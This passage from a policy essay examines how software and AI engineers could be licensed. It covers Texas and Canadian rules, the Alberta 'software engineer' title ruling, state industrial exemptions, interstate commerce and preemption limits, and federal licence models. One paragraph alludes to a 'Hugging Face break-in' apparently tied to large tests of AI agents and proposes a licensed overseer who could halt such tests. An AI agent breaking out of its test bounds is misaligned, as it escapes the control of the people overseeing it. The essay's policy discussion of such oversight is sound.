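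At about 14 passes a year, the exam would take about 70 years to produce a thousand engineers licensed to sign off on software. It may not last that long, because two years with 21 first-time candidates each would put it below the threshold that triggers a review.

The real supply is larger, because in most states a licensed electrical or control-systems engineer with enough software experience could legally take charge of software. A state could also license experienced developers without an exam when its law took effect, as Texas did in 1998. It would need to ask for fewer references from licensed engineers than Texas did, and it would be relying on people whose knowledge of software safety nobody had tested.

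### How Canada licenses software engineers

Canada is a useful comparison because it is also a federation whose provinces and territories regulate engineering. A person generally needs a licence to do work that applies engineering principles and affects life, health, property or public welfare, unless a licensed engineer supervises the work and takes responsibility for it. Working for a manufacturer does not usually exempt someone from this rule. Ontario exempts employees only for work on machinery and equipment that their company uses to make its products, not for designing the products.

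Under the rules as written, an Ontario company that designs an insulin pump needs a licensed engineer to take responsibility for engineering work on its software, while a video game company normally does not. Canadian regulators also restrict the title "engineer", so the games company can get into trouble for calling its programmers software engineers even though they need no licence to do the work.

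Two Canadian provinces made it easier for software engineers to qualify at around the same time as Texas. In June 1999 British Columbia's regulator said it would begin licensing software engineers who had a degree in computing, physics or certain kinds of engineering, and at least four years of software engineering experience. Texas required at least 12 years of experience from most applicants. Ontario then announced that people without an accredited engineering degree could qualify by passing written exams or by showing relevant experience beyond the usual four years. They also had to know the basics of software design, computer architecture and control theory, plus three of seven specialist areas.

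Graduates of accredited Canadian engineering programmes normally take no technical exam, so those with software engineering degrees have no equivalent of the Fundamentals exam to pass. Their one exam is the National Professional Practice Examination, which Professional Engineers Ontario's *Engineering Dimensions* (2025) describes as a two-and-a-half-hour test on ethics, professional practice, law and liability.

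It is hard to say how many software engineers have taken this route, because a Canadian licence, like most American ones, is not limited to one field. But a dispute in Alberta showed that many software companies did not intend to follow the rule on titles.

### Alberta frees the title

Jobber is an Edmonton company whose software helps plumbers, cleaners and similar businesses schedule jobs and send bills. Alberta's engineering regulator asked a court to stop Jobber from giving unlicensed employees titles such as "software engineer". Meanwhile, technology executives had complained to the province's premier that restricting the title made it harder to recruit, because companies in other countries used it freely.

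In November 2023 the Court of King's Bench of Alberta refused the regulator's request. The judge found that Jobber's employees were not practising engineering as the law defined it, and that their titles did not suggest to the public that they had a licence. There was also no evidence that the titles had put anyone at risk. A month later the provincial legislature changed the law so that people could call themselves software engineers without a licence.

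The change removed the licence requirement only for using the title. Someone in Alberta who designs software for a dangerous machine may still need a licence if the design counts as engineering. The ruling was about scheduling and billing software, so it is weak evidence of how a court would treat software for a pacemaker or a self-driving car. The ruling also fits Speed's distinction in Texas between engineered products and business software.

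Canada shows that a federation can license software engineers without a national law. Its regulators recognise one another's licences, and the remaining delays are getting shorter. Since January 2026, under a law that Professional Engineers Ontario supported, engineers licensed elsewhere in Canada have been able to start work in Ontario within ten days of having their credentials confirmed.

The comparison is limited because Canada has 12 engineering regulators, against 55 American jurisdictions, and never adopted the broad industry exemptions that most states did. American states would have to remove exemptions that companies have had for decades. Alberta loosened its rule while neighbouring provinces kept theirs, and a large American employer could put similar pressure on a state. Still, the hardest questions in Canada have been which software counts as engineering and whether anyone will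 enforce the answer. A single national board, like the one Sharma proposes for AI, would face both questions too.

### Voluntary certificates

A certificate avoids these legal problems because it is voluntary. Most general certificates for programmers have attracted little interest, as Knight and Leveson pointed out in 2002. ACM ran a certification programme in the early 1980s and dropped it because too few people wanted it. The IEEE Computer Society launched a certificate for experienced software developers in 2002, and only a few hundred people earned it in the first few years.

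The latest attempt is the Systems Software Integrator certificate from NICET, NSPE's certification body, which mostly tests technicians in fields such as fire alarms and highway inspection. The certificate is for people who fit software into larger systems. In its June 2026 newsletter, NICET (2026) invited applicants to join its "first-ever" certificate holders but did not say how many there were. It is too early to judge demand.

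Many more people earn a certificate when employers ask for it, because passing can get them a job. In the mid-2000s the US Defense Department began requiring staff and contractors in many computer security jobs to hold an approved certificate. The CISSP, one of the approved certificates, now has more than 150,000 holders worldwide, partly because of this rule and partly because banks and other companies also ask for it.

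Vickers wants public bodies to use their buying power in a similar way to encourage licensing. Where the law allows, they would require a licensed engineer to take charge of the software and electronics in products they buy. If there were too few licensed engineers to make this a requirement, they would favour bidders who offered one. A city could start with its traffic signals, and a company that objected could sell to other customers. The policy would give engineers a reason to get a licence without taking away anyone's right to write software. It would not affect products that governments do not buy, which include most cars and nearly all chatbots.

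## Why the state-based system is hard to extend to software

A city can ask for a licensed engineer when it buys traffic signals, but only a law can make private companies use one for a car or an insulin pump. States write the licensing laws. Most states define engineering broadly enough to cover dangerous software, but they exempt most of the people who write it.

### Does software count as engineering?

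The NCEES model law covers the design of products, machines and systems that could affect public safety. New York Education Law's *Definition of practice of engineering* (2014) similarly covers work on machines, equipment or processes "wherein the safeguarding of life, health and property is concerned". The Texas Occupations Code's *Texas Engineering Practice Act* has no such condition. It covers any work that requires engineering education, training and experience, including design work on an electronic consumer product, and the legislature asked for a liberal reading of it. None of the three definitions mentions software, but all seem to fit an insulin pump's dosing program.

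California's definition is also broad. BPELSG's *Professional Engineers Act* (2025), the state board's edition of the statute, describes a professional engineer as someone whose work requires education, training and experience in the engineering sciences. But California restricts practice only in civil, electrical and mechanical engineering. In other branches, such as nuclear and chemical engineering, anyone may do the work, but only licensees may use the title. Software isn't on California's list of branches, so to regulate someone training an AI model, the board would have to argue that the person was practising electrical engineering.

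In 2012 a group from IEEE-USA, the IEEE Computer Society and the Texas board tried to help other boards decide. IEEE's *Software Engineering Practice Standards* (2012) points out that an airliner's flight controls and a flight simulator game can contain software that does the same thing, yet only the airliner needs an engineer. The guide suggests asking whether the software:

- controls a device that could directly hurt someone if it malfunctioned
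- puts a person's or company's assets at more than the normal business risk
- could expose personal information in breach of the law
- works with another system in a way that does any of these things

The question about devices identifies safety-critical software quite well. The other questions cover much more software, such as a clinic's appointment system, because it holds private medical information. The guide leaves the final decision to each board, so a company could get a different answer in each of 55 jurisdictions.

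### The five common exemptions

Every state exempts some engineers. Swenty and Swenty (2023), in *A Study of EAC-ABET Civil Engineering Accreditation Curriculum Requirements and Exemption Provisions*, found 49 kinds of exemption, including one state's exemption for golf course designers. Arkansas had three and Virginia 26. Five kinds matter most for software:

| Who is exempt | States with the exemption | Effect on software |
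|---|---|---|
| People who work under a licensed engineer | 46 | A licensed lead could direct unlicensed programmers |
| Manufacturers' own engineers | 38 | Most software companies' staff need no licence if software counts as a product |
| Private utilities' employees | 32 | Software that controls a power grid may need no seal |
| Federal employees | 34 | Military programmers need no state licence |
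| State employees | 13 | An agency can build its own systems without one |

Counts of the states with licensing exemptions depend on how one reads the statutes. *After Tragedy, Calls To End License Exemption* (Hamilton, 2019) puts the number of states that exempt public utilities at only 16. Federal employees are generally exempt from state licensing law even where the statute does not mention them.

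The exemption for manufacturers' engineers is called the industrial exemption. California's version, in its Business and Professions Code, covers engineering by "a manufacturing, mining, public utility, research and development, or other industrial corporation" on its own products, systems or services. It extends to consultants and contract staff. The exemption fits an AI laboratory set up as a corporation very well.

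Texas lists "computer software" among the products a company may design without licensed engineers. New York's exemption, as the IEEE guide quoted it in 2012, covered manufacturing corporations and did not mention software. OpenAI might have trouble calling itself a manufacturer there, because it tells courts that ChatGPT is a service.

The exemptions in California, Texas, New York and Florida do not require a firm to sell its products outside the engineer's state, so a Texas company can sell software within Texas without an engineer's seal. Design World, however, describes the exemption as applying to firms whose products are sold outside the state.

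The Texas law allows the board to require, by rule, that a licensed engineer design and seal "certain manufactured products" if public safety requires it. Since the same section counts software as a manufactured product, the board could probably require a seal on insulin pump software without new legislation. Texas companies routinely sell software without a seal, so the board has evidently not used this power widely. If it tried, manufacturers would probably sue and argue that the seal was unnecessary.

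### Who won the exemptions, and why they survive

Paul Spinden's 2015 article *The Enigma of Engineering's Industrial Exemption to Licensure* covers the history of the exemption. According to a summary by Bracken, a former chair of Florida's engineering board, industrial firms and public utilities began campaigning around 1940 to exempt their employees from licensing laws, which 43 of the 48 states had by then. The companies did not try to repeal the laws. They argued to legislatures that the public did not need a firm's engineers to be licensed if the firm took responsibility for their work and was liable for their negligence.

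Some exemptions must be older than that, because NCEES has opposed the industrial exemption since 1937. *NSPE Makes Progress in Campaign Against Exemptions* (Golden, 2017) repeats a common view that the exemptions were concessions made to get the first licensing laws past industry opposition. Both accounts can be true if the exemptions began as compromises and companies later widened them.

The 1940 argument for the exemption, in which companies offered their own liability in exchange, fits software badly because software contracts usually cap what a customer can recover. A software company can therefore have the exemption while accepting little liability, at least when its customers lose only money. ASME's *Industrial Exemption* (2014), a statement by the mechanical engineers' society, supports the exemption for companies that are "properly insured" and have good safeguards. That condition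 is sensible, but the exemptions in California, Texas, New York and Florida don't include it.

The engineering societies have never agreed on what to do about industrial exemptions. NSPE used to recommend phasing them out, and its *Licensure Exemptions* (2023) now calls for eliminating exemptions altogether. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers strongly supported the industrial exemption in 2014, because "so many companies operate in several states" and the states' laws differ. Golden adds that most engineers in manufacturing get no encouragement from their employers to become licensed, so few have a personal reason to campaign for a change.

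The engineer Stuart Walesh argues in Machine Design's *Engineering Licensing-Exemptions Put the Public at Unnecessary Risk* that the exemptions contradict the promise in engineers' ethics codes to put public safety first. Swenty and Swenty cite Walesh when they say that exemptions played a significant part in the 1986 Challenger disaster. Challenger is a doubtful example because engineers at the company that made the shuttle's rocket boosters did object to the launch, and their managers overruled them. A licence would have helped only if the launch had needed an engineer's signature.

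Attempts at reform have mostly been defensive. In 2013 South Carolina's legislature considered exempting all manufacturers. Licensed engineers lobbied against the bill, and the final version exempted only work on aircraft, according to NSPE's *South Carolina PEs Push Back Against Industrial Exemption Bill* (2013). A Pennsylvania bill to repeal that state's industrial exemption, introduced in May 2013, was not due for a committee hearing until October 2014 (NSPE, 2014). Massachusetts acted within months of the Merrimack Valley explosions, but only on gas work.

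### One insulin pump, made in three states

Suppose a California laboratory trains a model to suggest insulin doses. A medical device company's team in Texas builds it into a pump, the company's factory in Minnesota makes the pump, and pharmacies sell it in every state. Here is who would need a licence under present law, and who would need one if every state adopted the NCEES model law, which has no industrial exemption:

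| Where | The work | Present law | NCEES model law |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Training the model | Nobody | A California licensee, if training counts as engineering |
| Texas | Designing the pump and its software | Nobody, if the team works for the device company | A Texas licensee in responsible charge |
| Minnesota | Making the pump to a finished design | Probably nobody | A Minnesota licensee, but only if the factory changes the design |
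| The other 47 states | Selling and using the pump | Nobody | Nobody |

Under present law, the pump could reach patients without any state board having examined anyone who worked on it. California's exemption for research and development corporations would cover the laboratory, and Texas's exemption for a company's own products would cover the design team.

In Texas, the answer changes if the device company hires an outside design firm. The exemption covers only people who do not offer engineering services to the public, so the firm would need a licensed engineer in charge, even though the company's own employees could write identical code without one.

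The NCEES model law would not require a licence for every programmer. Unlicensed employees could work under a licensee as long as they did not make final design decisions. Their companies would also need certificates of authorization, which are licences for firms, and each would have to name a licensed engineer as its managing agent. A board could then fine the company as well as discipline the engineer.

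But even the model law regulates only engineering done inside the state. If the pump injured someone in Ohio, Ohio's board would have no licensee to discipline. The patient would have to complain to the board in Texas, which could question the engineer who sealed the pump but would have little power over the people in California who trained the model.

### Nobody issues a permit for software

Building departments enforce PE licensing by refusing permits to anyone without sealed drawings. Licensing has depended on permits from the beginning. Swenty and Swenty recount that Wyoming required a map with each application to use water for irrigation. Clarence Johnston, the state engineer, found most of the maps inaccurate and lobbied for the 1907 licensing law so that only qualified people could draw them. Johnston's office received every application and could send back a bad one, but no state office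 receives a new version of a program before people start using it.

Some software does need outside approval. The FDA reviews insulin pumps, and a state government can check the software it buys. The model law already forbids public agencies to do engineering work unless a licensed engineer is in charge, and a state could apply that rule to the software its agencies write. The September agenda of California's engineering board included two AI bills, one about utilities and the other about automated decisions in state agencies (BPELSG, 2026). The state already has some control in both areas, because it regulates utilities and its own agencies use the automated systems.

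### Moving the work to another state

A bridge can't move, so its engineer needs a license from the state where it stands. But if California repealed its licensing exemption, an AI company could move the people who approve its releases to Nevada and transfer the model there in minutes.

A state could regulate software as it does bridges, based on where people use it rather than where engineers write it. For example, it could ban the sale of an insulin pump in the state unless a licensed engineer had sealed the pump's software. The manufacturer would then have to comply or stop selling the pump in that state, even if it moved its engineers elsewhere.

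Dozens of legislatures might not have to act, because one large state's requirement can affect products sold elsewhere. About one American in nine lives in California. If California required an engineer's seal on pump software, a pump maker would be unlikely to leave that market or maintain a separate program for other states, so the seal would in practice cover pumps sold in Ohio too. Carmakers have often built cars for many states to California's emissions rules for the same reason. This approach works less well for an AI model that anyone can download free, because its publisher may have no sales in California to lose.

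### Fifty sets of rules and few software experts

If many states did act, their rules could conflict. One board might require a seal on every update, and another only on updates that could affect safety. Satisfying both would be harder than paying for the licences. If a licence cost $150 a year, an engineer could hold one in every state for $7,500 a year, far less than the engineer's salary.

The PE system already reduces such differences through shared exams and comity. States could also sign a compact under which a licence from one is valid in all of them, as about 40 states have done for nurses. These tools make it easier to recognise a qualified person, but the states would still need a common definition of which software requires that person's seal, and no jurisdiction has adopted even the present model law word for word.

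The boards would also need people who could judge software. Most of their members are engineers or surveyors from established fields. The IEEE guide warns that even checking an applicant's experience would be difficult, because whether programming counts as engineering depends on what the program controls.

The model law funds each board from its own fees, with no money from general taxes. If 300 software engineers each paid $100 a year, the board would collect $30,000, which would not pay for one experienced investigator. The best response is for boards to share the cost. The model law lets them appoint committees and hire contractors, so twenty boards could pay for one panel of software experts and send it their difficult cases. NCEES, which already runs the exams, could run the panel.

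### Limits on regulating interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts infer from this that a state may not favour its own businesses over outsiders, or burden interstate trade far more than the local benefit justifies. If California required an engineer's seal on software, a company could argue that the rule would in effect regulate engineers in Texas.

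The Supreme Court weakened that argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens, wherever the farm was. Producers objected that nearly all the farms were in other states. The Court rejected their challenge and held that a state law is not invalid just because it affects how people work elsewhere.

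A rule requiring an engineer's seal on every pump sold in California would therefore have a good chance of surviving a legal challenge, provided it treated local and outside companies alike. It would be much more vulnerable if the engineer had to live in California. The safest version would accept a licence from any state with similar standards. The operator of an online service could still object if several states imposed incompatible requirements on the same program, since it cannot easily run a different version for each state.

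Courts give a state more freedom when it spends its own money. A rule that California will buy only software sealed by a Professional Engineer is therefore easier to defend than a rule about what everyone else may buy.

### Federal preemption

Federal law can still override a state law that survives those challenges. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that the administration considered burdensome. It told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States with laws on the list risked losing some federal broadband money. The order also called for a bill to override state AI laws, except those on child safety and on state governments' purchase and use of AI.

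An executive order cannot cancel a state law. To override one, the administration has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute, or persuade Congress to pass a new statute. New York's governor signed the state's frontier AI law about a week after the order.

A House draft bill from June 2026 would bar, for three years, state laws aimed at AI model development. It has not become law, and California, New York and Illinois have kept their frontier AI laws in the meantime.

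Whether a state licence for AI engineers would survive such a statute depends on how the state wrote it. A state version of Sharma's licence, which people would need to train a commercial model, would apply specifically to model development and would almost certainly not survive. A law requiring a seal on all safety-critical software would have a better chance, because it would cover a pump whether its software used a trained model or a simple formula. A purchasing rule would be even more likely to survive if the final statute followed the order's exception.

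The three-year bar might matter less than it seems, unless the statute also stops states from preparing to license. NCEES took nearly four years to go from approving its software exam to first giving it, so a state that began work on an AI exam now might not be ready to license anyone before the bar expired.

Older federal laws may be a bigger obstacle for dangerous products. The law on medical devices bars states from imposing safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court used it to block a patient's lawsuit over a heart catheter that had passed the FDA's strictest review. A manufacturer could argue that a state rule requiring an engineer's seal on pump software is also an additional requirement. The FDA's rules let states license doctors, pharmacists and others who use or sell devices, but do not extend this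 to the engineers who design them.

Cars and aircraft raise similar problems. A state may not set its own standard for an aspect of a car's performance that a federal safety standard already covers, unless the two are identical. Courts leave most questions of aircraft safety to the federal government. A state could argue that it is regulating a person's qualifications, not the product. That argument is reasonable, but it is weaker when the rule bans the sale of products without an engineer's seal. The state licence is therefore legally weakest for aircraft, cars and medical devices, whose software standards would be the easiest to base an exam on.

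### Federal licences for pilots, reactor operators and patent practitioners

Congress could avoid most of these problems by creating a federal licence. It already does this for several occupations:

| | What the applicant needs | What the licence allows | Who can take it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilot | Flying experience, a medical certificate, a written test and a flight test | Flying passengers, with a separate rating for each type of large aircraft | The FAA, with an appeal to the NTSB |
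| Reactor operator | A medical examination, a written exam and an operating test | Running the controls of a particular nuclear plant | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Patent practitioner | Scientific or technical training, good character and a 100-question exam | Representing inventors before the Patent Office | The Patent Office |

Knight and Leveson found that the PE system could let a bridge engineer approve a pacemaker. Ratings like a pilot's would solve this problem. A federal board could give software engineers separate ratings for medical devices, vehicles and AI agents, and require a new test before they moved from one field to another.

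The reactor operator's licence comes closest to what might have helped in the Hugging Face break-in. A licensed operator must be at the controls whenever a reactor is running. A similar rule could require a licensed person to watch large tests of AI agents, with the authority to stop them. Reactor operators also face regular retesting, which would suit a field that changes as quickly as AI. But an operator's licence ends when the operator stops working for the plant. If an AI company could end engineers' licences by firing them, licensing would do little to help them stand up to the company.

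A federal licence can override state law, as it does for patent practitioners. Alexander Sperry, who was registered with the Patent Office but was not a lawyer, prepared patent applications in Tampa. Florida's bar accused him of practising law without a licence, and the Florida courts agreed. In *Sperry v. Florida* (1963), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed them because a state cannot forbid work that a federal licence expressly allows. The patent licence is also open to people with computer science degrees, who would not qualify for a PE licence under the NCEES model law.

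Federal licenses for pilots and reactor operators cover operating equipment rather than designing it. A pilot flies an aircraft somebody else designed, and a reactor operator follows procedures written for one plant. Examiners can test both in a simulator. A federal board would have no such test for an engineer who approves general chatbots, and its mistakes would affect the whole country.

Congress could also leave licensing to the states and use federal rules to require a licensed engineer for certain work. Golden cites several such rules. In 2016 the Environmental Protection Agency required PEs for some work on landfills and on emissions from oil and gas sites. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the Interior Department required a PE to approve certain changes to the casing and cement in offshore wells. Under such rules, a company needs a licensed engineer for that work even in a state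 that exempts its staff from licensing.

Federal rules that require a Professional Engineer (PE) to approve specific work are easier to pass than a new licensing system. If Congress gave it clear authority, for example, the FDA could require a PE to seal the dosing software in insulin pumps. But such rules are also easier to weaken. In 2020 the Environmental Protection Agency changed its oil and gas rule to let companies use a qualified in-house engineer instead of a PE.
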